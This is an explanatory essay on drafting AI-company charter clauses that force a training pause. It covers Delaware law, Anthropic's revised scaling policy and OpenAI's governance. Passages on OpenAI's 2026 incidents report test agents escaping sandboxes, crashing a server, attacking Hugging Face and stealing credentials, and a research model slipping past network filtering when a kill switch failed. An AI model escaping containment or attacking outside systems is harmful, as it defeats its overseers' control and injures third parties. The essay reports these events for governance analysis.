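# Drafting Charter Pause Triggers That Courts Can Apply

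## What a charter pause trigger is and what it is made of

A charter pause trigger is a clause in an AI company's certificate of incorporation that requires the company to stop training its models if a stated condition is met. The certificate of incorporation, or charter, is the document that founders file with a state government to create a corporation. Charters have long included terms that take effect only when a specified event occurs. A common one gives preferred stockholders seats on the board if the company misses their dividends for long enough. Since 2023, AI developers have published safety policies in a similar if-then form: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before going further. A pause trigger moves this kind of promise from the policy to the charter.

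The wording is the hard part because a judge may have to settle a disagreement about whether the company has to stop. That judge has probably never trained a model and has to work from the words of the clause and the evidence the two sides bring.

### The charter and the documents below it

Stockholders own a corporation's shares and elect its board of directors, which runs the business or supervises the executives who do. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* (DGCL), a charter must contain only a few things, including the company's name, its registered office, its purpose and the shares it may issue. The purpose can be as broad as any lawful activity. Section 102(b)(1) also allows optional provisions for the management of the business, and any provision "creating, defining, limiting and regulating" the powers of the corporation, its directors and its stockholders, as long as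 it is not contrary to Delaware law. A pause trigger would be one of these optional provisions. The Secretary of State keeps each charter as a permanent public record, so an investor or lender can read the restriction before committing money.

Bylaws, which rank next, are the internal rules on matters such as meetings, notice and officers, and under section 109(b) they may not be inconsistent with the charter. Board resolutions, which are directors' votes on particular decisions, rank below bylaws because directors cannot vote to override the charter's limits on their powers. Contracts do not fit neatly into the ranking. The other party can enforce a contract against the company or release the company from it, but a contract cannot give the directors a power that the charter withholds.

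A published policy ranks lowest. It can have legal consequences, for instance if a company misleads investors about what it does, but under corporate law the people who adopted it can ordinarily replace it whenever they like. Amending a charter generally requires the directors to propose the change, holders of a majority of the voting stock to approve it, and the company to file the amendment publicly.

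A US company can incorporate in any state, wherever its offices are, and that state's law then governs relations among its stockholders, directors and officers. Roughly two-thirds of the Fortune 500 have chosen Delaware. The usual explanations are its flexible statute, which the legislature revises almost every year, its large body of case law, and its specialist court. Delaware remains the default, although some well-known companies, including Tesla, have left in recent years.

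The specialist court is the Court of Chancery. Its judges, a chancellor and several vice chancellors, sit without juries, spend much of their time on corporate disputes and explain their decisions in written opinions. As a court of equity, it can order a company to do something or stop doing it, as well as award money. Appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court. A dispute over a pause trigger in a Delaware charter would most likely start in Chancery.

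### What training is

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It consists of an enormous set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into a prediction of what text comes next. Training sets the weights. The computer predicts the next fragment of a passage, compares the prediction with the real text, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this across trillions of fragments, on many thousands of chips, for weeks or months. After this stage, called pretraining, developers train the model further on examples of good behavior and on tasks where success earns a reward. They save copies along the way, so they can halt a training run and resume it later. They measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual steps of arithmetic. Releasing the finished model to customers is a separate decision, and a company can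 stop either training or release without stopping the other.

### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

A charter clause is worth the trouble because a company can rewrite its own safety policy. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has rewritten its policy on pausing.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, tied levels of model capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASL-2, ASL-3 and so on). *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 commentary, quotes the first version's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if model capabilities got ahead of the safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before the next level.

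Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version of the old policy, contained an explicit pause commitment that was fairly carefully drafted for a voluntary policy. If a model needed the ASL-3 Security Standard and Anthropic could not yet meet it, the company would monitor any new model during pretraining. If the new model's capabilities were "comparable or greater", Anthropic promised that "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". It defined "comparable or greater" as at least one times the first model's effective compute, a measure that combines raw computation with improvements in algorithms.

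It was also easy to escape. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decided whether a model had reached a threshold and how to interpret ambiguous text. A footnote let Anthropic lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections. The board could change the whole policy without a stockholder vote. It had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in choosing directors, but did not need the trustees' agreement.

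On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the document with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic put the more demanding safeguards in the second group and said "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The old policy had aimed to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argued for focusing on the total risk across all developers. It reasoned that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

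Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the announcement that accompanied the new version. Its capability thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. The results of a long laboratory trial it supported were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to build some safeguards for the higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report in which the strictest standard for protecting model weights is "currently not possible". The company considered defining the higher levels so that compliance would be easy, but rejected that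 as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on and does not treat as hard commitments. It also promised Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. An appendix still includes a promise to delay development, but only for highly capable models and only in two cases, both of which depend on competitors and on Anthropic's own assessment of the evidence. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and only for as long as it believes its lead is significant. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can show their risks are contained, until it matches them.

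Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, was the fifth version in under five months and the ninth since 2023. In April the company had added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. By July the company had written that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases outside the appendix. In November its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, though he wants to slow it down. He added that the company would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. A stockholder could not enforce any of these statements as a duty to pause, because each depends on what management believes at the time.

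None of this shows bad faith. As *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out, the policy included the right to revise from the start, and the argument about careless rivals is serious. That argument counts even more strongly against a charter clause, because a company cannot fix a mistaken charter at the next board meeting. Someone who fully accepts Anthropic's reasoning should not want an unconditional pause trigger. But the episode does show that a pause commitment the board can remove on its own will last only as long as the board agrees with it, and the board is most likely to change its mind when the pause is about to hurt the company.

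### The six parts of a trigger

Suppose a founder puts this sentence in the charter: "The company shall pause if its models become too dangerous." To apply it, a judge would need to know which company the clause binds, what activity it forbids, what fact triggers it, who finds that fact, what exceptions there are, and when training may start again. The clause identifies the company poorly and barely covers the other points.

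"The company" is the corporation that filed the charter. AI developers are usually groups of corporations, and the one that runs the training may be a subsidiary or joint venture with its own charter. It may therefore be unclear whether the clause covers a training run that the parent pays for and a subsidiary carries out.

The founder's sentence also leaves "pause" undefined. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company held back general release. Under the founder's sentence, a company could do the same, keep training its next model during the delay, and tell the court that it had paused. The judge would have to decide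 whether "pause" covers training, release or both, and whether it covers a run already under way or a small experiment.

"Too dangerous" is the worst part of the clause because it is an opinion, and the clause needs a fact. Anthropic's attempts show how hard it is to find a replacement. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.2 defined this threshold as two years of average progress in one year. Anthropic estimated that training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and that improvements after training were worth another 3-fold. Together these give about 35-fold a year, or roughly 1,000-fold over two years. A court could not easily check that figure, because Anthropic labels the last factor an informal estimate. If that factor were 2 instead of 3, the threshold would fall to about 550-fold, so a company that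 wanted to keep training would hire an expert to argue about it.

Anthropic reworked the definition in versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4, and in version 3.4 acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". On November 10, 2026, the company amended its share prospectus to state that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares that filing with the technical report for Anthropic's newest model, dated one day earlier, in which the company judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met it. In Zinner's view, both can be true because the filing rests on what Anthropic expects from future models, while the report is about a single existing one. The founder's clause refers to "its models", which leaves unclear whether a forecast would trigger it or the dangerous model must already exist.

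The sentence does not specify who decides whether the danger exists. A judge could hear experts and make an independent finding about the danger, or could ask only whether the directors honestly believed that the models were safe enough. The second kind of lawsuit is much easier for the company to win. Under every version of the RSP described here, the company's own executives decide.

It also contains no exceptions, which invites argument about whether a judge would read one in. The company might seek an exception for a short training run that repairs a dangerous fault, for work that the government has ordered, or for when a rival is about to overtake it. Anthropic's footnote on lowering safeguards was an exception of that last kind, and it was broad enough to cancel the commitment it qualified.

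Finally, the founder has not said when the pause ends, so it is unclear whether the company could resume after a day. Version 2.2 was better on this point because it required training to stay stopped until the security standard was in place and Anthropic had established that it was sufficient for the model. The November delay had a date, but Johnson reports that Amodei could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". If a restart condition depends on the company's own satisfaction, a judge has very little to test. If there is no condition, the judge must invent one or let the company choose when to restart.

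## What AI companies' charters and regulator agreements say about safety

OpenAI and Anthropic have both put safety terms in documents more durable than a policy. OpenAI's terms are in its certificate of incorporation and in agreements with two state attorneys general. Anthropic has a purpose clause and a special share that lets a trust elect most of the board. These terms specify who makes safety decisions and what those people should consider, but not when training has to stop.

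Both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit corporations whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. There is little experience with PBCs this large. Those already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Google and Meta build their models inside conventional corporations, whose directors have no stated public benefit to weigh.

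### OpenAI's certificate and its agreements with two states

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2024 its leaders proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the commercial business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed the proposal, and OpenAI dropped it. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit still controls.

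OpenAI accepted conditions in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025). Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection on much the same conditions, which she summarized in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025). Disputes over the California memorandum go to a court in San Francisco, not to Delaware's Court of Chancery.

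One condition concerns the PBC's certificate and requires directors to "consider only the Mission" on "safety and security issues", so they may not weigh stockholders' financial interests or anything else. This is strong language for a for-profit company, but it limits only the reasons directors may act on and doesn't require them to take any particular action. Directors could consider only the mission and still vote to keep training because they believe humanity is better off if OpenAI reaches AGI before someone less careful does. Anthropic used a similar argument when it dropped its pause commitment.

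It is also unclear which issues count. Under the memorandum, every decision of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee counts, but that helps only after the committee has acted.

The committee consists of nonprofit directors. Its chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the PBC's board but may attend all of its meetings. The committee can require "mitigation measures", "up to and including" a halt to a model's release. It can use this power even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", so it may be stricter than OpenAI's published thresholds. However, this term does not require the committee to act when a model crosses a threshold.

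It is less clear whether the committee could stop training. "Mitigation measures" is a broad phrase, and the committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment". Development ordinarily includes training. But "up to and including" usually introduces the most drastic item in a range, which here is halting a release. A lawyer for OpenAI would also point out that the attorneys general negotiated for months and could have added the word "training".

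A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC may answer the question. It is supposed to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, in line with "current practice" before the restructuring. If starting a training run is one of those actions, this right is more useful than the power to order mitigation, because the run could not begin until the committee approved it.

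But OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board consent that sets out the committee's authority, and an outsider cannot easily find out what "current practice" was in the fall of 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocates who opposed the restructuring, reported in September that OpenAI had not even revealed whether the approval right was still in place. OpenAI must send California's Attorney General material amendments to the contract and advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Neither provision requires the Attorney General's consent, although abolishing the committee's power outright would breach the memorandum.

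The nonprofit controls the PBC through its Class N stock, which gives it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which draws on the certificate, other stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of act, including changing the mission, selling the company and creating new stock with the right to vote for directors. This list protects the nonprofit's control but does not include starting a dangerous training run.

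The OpenAI Charter, which is a statement of principles and not a certificate of incorporation, comes closer to a trigger. OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. This ties a stop to an event outside the company, although people could argue over every word describing that event. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general to publish the Charter and use its principles. Not For Private Gain pointed out in 2025 that the promise would have to be in the certificate to bind the PBC legally, and that OpenAI had not put it there.

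### Anthropic's purpose clause and its trust

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, a step companies take before selling shares to the public. It gives the public benefit in the company's certificate as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) quotes the 2021 certificate, in which the goal was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Although the goal changed, both versions have Anthropic develop and maintain AI. "Responsible" is the only word that could support a pause, and nothing in the clause would help a judge decide what it requires.

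Anthropic presents the clause as a permission. In its account of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company says the clause gives the board "legal latitude" to weigh the wider effects of a decision, such as whether to deploy a system, alongside the stockholders' financial interests. It says it created the trust because it did not think this latitude was enough.

The trust holds the only share of Class T stock, which lets the trustees elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. The share generally carries no other vote. To cause a pause, the trustees would have to conclude that one was needed, replace any directors who disagreed, and wait for the new board to vote. The trustees have no duty to consider whether a pause is needed.

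The directors chosen by the trust might lose a board vote. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, examines the certificate that Anthropic adopted in September, before the offering. The trust filled four of the board's seven seats, but one of the four was vacant in early October, so the board could split three to three. The chief executive would then normally break the tie.

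The same certificate contains a term that works a little like a trigger. Anthropic must notify the trust before it takes certain actions, and loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. A major developer's charter therefore already ties a duty to a model's capability, but the duty is only to give notice. The trust's right to notice is not new. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes advance notice of key board actions that may materially affect the business. The trustees decide how to respond to a notice, under a trust agreement that was still unpublished when loops wrote.

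For the public offering, Anthropic planned a further share, Class F, for a company its seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything stockholders decide, including the election of directors the trust does not choose, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. It lapses once that company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Other employees get Class E stock, which votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, a pause the trustees wanted would last only as long as those two groups tolerated it.

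The S-1's cover page summarizes the purpose clause and all five classes of stock. The summary does not mention stopping training, or any test result that would require it. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a refusal to slow down unilaterally. On this reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but wants any further restraint to apply across the industry.

The table classifies the main terms at both companies.

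| Term | What the term provides | Who decides | Standard | Does an outside fact compel a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: mission-only rule | Directors "consider only" the mission | PBC directors | The mission, on safety and security issues | No |
| OpenAI: mitigation power | Committee may "require" measures | Safety and Security Committee | The mission, with no fixed threshold | No |
| OpenAI: approval right | Committee approves PBC actions | Safety and Security Committee | Practice before the restructuring | None in the published description |
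| OpenAI: Class N stock | Nonprofit appoints, removes and approves | Nonprofit's board | Duties to the nonprofit and its mission | No |
| OpenAI Charter | OpenAI stops competing and assists | No outside decision-maker named in the promise | A suitable rival is close to AGI | Yes, but the promise is outside the certificate |
| Anthropic: purpose clause | Company develops and maintains AI | Board | Balance of three interests | No |
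| Anthropic: Class T stock | Trust elects and removes directors | Trustees | Unpublished trust agreement | No |
| Anthropic: notice right | Company notifies the trust | Trustees, once notified | Certain actions, such as transferring a capable model | No, only a notice |

### How OpenAI has used its authority

The best evidence about the committee is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI. In the passage that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter recalled two occasions on which the committee "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Kolter also said that the committee's questions before a final review had led to delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back.

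So the committee does affect releases. But Kolter used the word "requested", while the agreements use "require", and a company's compliance with a request doesn't show whether it had to comply. The reasons for the two requests are not public, and neither are the dates, so the requests may predate the agreements.

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had a safety problem well before any release. It was testing its models' hacking skills in sandboxes, computing environments cut off from the outside world. From May 12, AI agents in separate sandboxes were exchanging messages on an improvised board. On June 27, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on July 7.

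The agents then got back onto the internet. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and disclosed this on July 21.

Someone at OpenAI could have stopped the tests on June 27 or July 7, but the terms in the table did not require anyone to do so. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has since said the committee would oversee its investigation.

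The first pause came in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model the company was about to release, might meet the Critical threshold for hacking ability. That threshold is set in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published safety policy. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which models earn rewards for success, for two weeks on its latest models for deployment. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28.

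It is not clear who inside OpenAI ordered this. Not For Private Gain describes it as a decision by the company and an example of the Preparedness Framework in effect. The group cites only Kolter's testimony as evidence that the committee has used its power to halt releases.

OpenAI's framework requires development to stop once a model reaches a Critical capability in certain fields. This rule is the closest thing to a pause trigger that OpenAI has published, but it is in the kind of document that a company can most easily rewrite. An internal Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI had meant to add safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that by September the company had designated Astra as Critical in hacking and restarted its largest run without updating the framework. In May, OpenAI had also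 published a narrower framework, written to comply with California and European Union law, that omits the stopping rule.

There is also a dispute about the staff behind these judgments. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

A second pause followed a separate escape on September 20. An internal research model found a gap in the internet filtering around its training environment, and a kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026). OpenAI's incident report links the pause to this escape. TechSpot, like the reports on the August pause, attributes the pause only to OpenAI. A charter could name an escape as a trigger, since an escape has a date and leaves computer logs,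 but in September the pause happened because OpenAI chose to respond that way.

### How critics and the companies read these terms

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony has since weakened that objection. In 2025, Not For Private Gain called the committee's approval rights the most important improvement on OpenAI's original plan, but after the Hugging Face attack it rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule.

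The group's doubts are mostly about the people who hold the power. All of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, and had not done so by September. The group found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the PBC's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to prefer speed.

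Jennings described the outcome as a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, gave a different account at the trial, testifying that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain treats this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the nonprofit as an overseer. But Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so his remark is weaker evidence than the group suggests.

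Anthropic describes its trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four in office in October were the head of a health charity, the director of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That matters if the trustees themselves have to recognize that a model is dangerous.

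Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's terms left it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come if the public benefit "becomes costly". Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so a long halt to training would be very costly.

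## How far a charter may limit the board

The charter terms at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly determine who sits on the board and what directors may consider. A pause trigger goes further because it takes one decision away from the directors. Delaware law generally lets a charter do this, but the state's courts and legislature reworked the rules on limiting boards between 2024 and 2026 and left some questions open.

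### What the statute allows

Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL), in *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, provides that directors manage a corporation's business or direct the people who do, "except as may be otherwise provided" in the DGCL or the charter. A company can therefore limit the board's authority in its charter, but the exception does not mention bylaws or board policies.

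Under the statute's next sentence, a charter that uses this exception determines how far the board's "powers and duties" reach and who holds them ("to such extent and by such person or persons"). The reference to persons lets a charter give a board power to someone else, such as a safety trustee who decides when training stops. "To such extent" seems to let a charter shrink a power without giving it to anyone, and an automatic pause trigger would rely on those words.

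In *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a charter provision that let the company's general counsel break ties on the board, as Court of Chancery judge Laster (2024) summarizes the case in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*. Directors may not delegate their duty to manage the company, but the Supreme Court saw no conflict where the stockholders had delegated the power through the charter.

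Section 102(b)(1) also lets a charter limit directors' powers in any way that is not contrary to Delaware law. In 1952 the Delaware Supreme Court read that exception to cover conflicts with a statute or with public policy "settled by the common law or implicit in the General Corporation Law itself".

Some charter terms have failed this test. In 1968 the Court of Chancery struck down one that let only holders of 25% of the stock inspect the company's books, because the DGCL gives that right to any stockholder. In 2000 it rejected terms that named directors in advance and gave them permanent tenure. A clause that barred its own amendment would fail too. A pause trigger does not take away a stockholder's statutory right, and the DGCL does not require a company to train models or run any other particular business. An opponent would therefore have to rely on public policy, most obviously the policy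 that directors must be free to use their own judgment, which was at the center of the Moelis litigation.

### The 2024 rulings

Ken Moelis took his investment bank public in April 2014. The day before the shares began trading, the company signed a governance agreement with him and three affiliates. The board needed his prior approval for 18 categories of action, including borrowing more than $20 million, adopting the annual budget and renaming the company. He could also choose candidates for a majority of the board seats. He kept these rights after selling much of his stock, though by early 2024 he owned only about 6.5% of the equity.

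A pension fund that owned stock sued in 2023, arguing that the founder's agreement violated section 141(a). The company replied that every contract limits a board. An exclusive supply contract stops the company from buying elsewhere, and a loan agreement may penalize it for paying a dividend. The company argued that if section 141(a) invalidated the founder's agreement, it would invalidate those contracts too.

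Vice Chancellor Laster first asked whether the agreement was an internal governance arrangement or an outside commercial deal, a distinction he thought a court could draw. *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co*, an analysis by the law firm Cadwalader, lists some of his factors, including whether the DGCL itself provides for such agreements, whether the parties are all insiders of the corporation, and whether the terms control how insiders use corporate power. The Moelis agreement was an easy case because it was not part of any commercial transaction and the board had no right to end it.

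For governance arrangements, Laster then applied a test from *Abercrombie v. Davies*, a 1956 Chancery decision. An arrangement fails if it takes away a very substantial part of the directors' duty to use "their own best judgment" in running the company, or if it tends to substantially limit their freedom on management policy. He considered the 18 approval rights together, found that they covered virtually everything the directors might do, and wrote that with those rights in place "the Board is not really a board".

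The judge struck down the approval rights on February 23, 2024, along with several terms on the board's size, vacancies, recommendations and committees. Eleven days earlier, he had rejected the argument that the fund had waited too long to sue, because delay could not make the terms valid if they were void, as the fund claimed.

Laster wrote in the same opinion that Moelis could have achieved "the vast majority of what he wanted" through the charter. Even one preferred share with special voting rights would have achieved most of this, because its terms would have become part of the charter. In a footnote, he cautioned that a charter might not be able to restrict the board's role in mergers and charter amendments, and that it was unclear whether a charter could require a stockholder's approval before the board acted on them.

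Three months later, Laster (2024), in *Wagner v. BRP Group, Inc.*, applied the test to an insurance business whose founder held similar rights. Besides the conflict with section 141(a), the founder's approval right over senior officers conflicted with section 142, which covers how a company chooses them, and his right over charter amendments conflicted with section 242, which sets the amendment procedure. After the lawsuit began, the founder had agreed to give his approval whenever all the independent directors voted for an action. Laster held that this cured the conflict with section 141(a), because the remaining restriction was procedural, but did not cure the other two. Charter drafters therefore cannot rely on the exception in section 141(a) to override other sections, which have their own rules about what a charter may change.

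*Seavitt v. N-Able*, another 2024 Chancery decision, reached similar conclusions about a third company's governance agreement.

### The legislature's response

These rulings alarmed companies that had signed such agreements. The Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2024) explains that corporations routinely sign contracts that directly or indirectly infringe on the board's power to manage. The Delaware General Assembly responded within months with *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), which the governor signed on July 17.

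The act added section 122(18) to the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers*. Despite section 141(a), a corporation may now promise current or prospective stockholders, by contract, that it will restrict its own actions, that it will seek someone's approval before acting, or that it or its board will do something. The directors decide the minimum the stockholder must give in return, which can be as little as agreeing to take or not take some action.

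The amendment took effect on August 1, 2024. It did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the Moelis appeal continued under the old law.

### The reversal and the new test for void acts

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed on January 20, 2026, because the fund had sued too late. Justice Gary Traynor wrote for all five members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Moelis Founder's Veto Rights Restored by Delaware Top Court* (2026). The court relied on laches, a defense against a plaintiff whose unreasonable delay has harmed the other side. Davis, Duffy and colleagues explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* that the claim arose when the company signed the agreement in 2014, and that the court presumed harm from a nine-year wait.

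Laches can bar a challenge only to a voidable act, so the court had to decide whether the founder's rights were void. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation of Stockholder Agreement* (2026) quotes the court's description of voidable acts as those within a corporation's power "though not properly authorized". The court concluded that the fund had not shown that "there are no lawful means by which Moelis could accomplish its desired governance arrangements". The company could have put each of the challenged terms in its charter, and the court found no mandatory rule that would have prevented this. The terms were therefore voidable at worst.

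*Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.* (Laster, 2026) gives the fullest account of the new test. Laster, the judge whom the Supreme Court had reversed in *Moelis*, issued the opinion on June 30, 2026. The case concerned six approval rights that an insurance company had given its founders. The parties had settled by narrowing some of the rights and adding an exception for the directors' fiduciary duties. Laster had held off approving the settlement since 2024 because a court cannot approve void terms. After the reversal, he no longer saw voidness as an obstacle.

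Laster called the new approach "hypothetical legal significance". If the corporation could have reached the result by any lawful route, the act is voidable, meaning that it takes effect unless someone successfully challenges it. The route need not produce exactly the same result. For example, the founder's contract could not be changed without his consent, while a charter can always be amended. But a charter can give similar protection by requiring a particular stockholder's vote. Laster reads the test as covering corporate acts generally, not only governance agreements. On his reading, several leading cases on void stock would now be decided differently.

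He also found it hard to see how *Abercrombie* "remains good law", because courts used to treat limits on the board outside the charter as void and must now treat them as voidable if a charter could have contained them. *Abercrombie* might still help a court decide whether a contract conflicts with section 141(a).

### What the reversal settles for a charter clause

The Supreme Court stressed that it offered "no opinion" on whether the challenged terms were valid. It therefore did not decide whether the 18 approval rights violated section 141(a), whether Laster was right to separate governance arrangements from commercial contracts, or what would have happened if the fund had sued promptly. The amendment makes these questions less important for new contracts with stockholders but does not resolve them.

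The court's premise that the terms could lawfully have gone in a charter is more useful to someone drafting a pause trigger. The court needed this premise to call the terms voidable or apply laches, so it was more than a passing remark. As Laster points out, a term that could lawfully go in a charter cannot violate a mandatory rule or Delaware public policy. He concludes that a court need not consider whether a charter's approval rights together leave the board with too little to do, and that those rights may be very detailed and may apply before the board acts. The doubts he raised in a 2024 footnote also seem to be gone.

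A charter can apparently require directors to get permission before they adopt a budget, take on debt or hire a senior officer. That helps the case for a pause trigger, which looks modest by comparison because it stops one activity and leaves the company free to sell its existing models and run the rest of its business.

The Moelis decision does not prove that every pause trigger is valid. Ken Moelis could have approved a loan as soon as the board asked, but under an automatic trigger there may be nobody who can permit training until the restart condition is met. The court did not consider a complete stop on a company's main activity or review an actual charter clause.

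The court also put the burden on the fund to show that no lawful route existed, though it acknowledged that it had found no Delaware precedent on that point. A finding that a challenger failed to rule out a charter provision is weaker support than a decision upholding one. Much of Laster's reading also rests on the Supreme Court's silence. The Supreme Court did not adopt the plaintiff's argument that some board powers are beyond a charter's reach, and Laster infers that it rejected the argument. The inference is sensible, but Laster made it as a trial judge approving a settlement that both sides wanted, and the Supreme Court could disagree.

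A court is therefore fairly likely to uphold a narrow clause that stops defined training runs. It would be more likely to find that a clause violates public policy if the clause indefinitely shut down nearly everything the company does.

Whether the clause is void or voidable would matter a great deal in that dispute, because investors have little reason to attack a pause trigger before it stops anything. Laches may defeat a challenge to the basic validity of a voidable clause brought many years after its adoption, but an investor could attack a void clause for the first time on the day training stops. When a company could not lawfully impose a limit one way, it could usually have used its charter instead. A limit that cannot lawfully go in the charter may have no other lawful route, so a serious mistake about what a charter may do could leave the clause void.

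### A charter clause compared with a contract

A company could put its pause rule in a section 122(18) contract instead. For example, it could promise a foundation that owns one share that it will not train models above a stated capability until an outside laboratory approves its safeguards. The section does not require a stockholder vote, and the approving party does not have to own stock. OpenAI's unpublished contract with its nonprofit, which holds the Class N stock, may be such an agreement.

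A contract is also easier to correct than a charter provision. If the capability test turns out to be useless, the company and the foundation can quickly agree to replace it. But they can cancel the whole promise just as quickly, for example if the foundation's trustees change their minds or the company offers them something they want more. The other stockholders, who would vote on a charter amendment, would have no say.

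Bylaws are a worse choice than the charter for limiting the board. Laster notes that section 122(18) covers only contracts in which each side gives something, so lawyers advising companies still treat stockholder proposals for bylaws that restrict the board as invalid under section 141(a).

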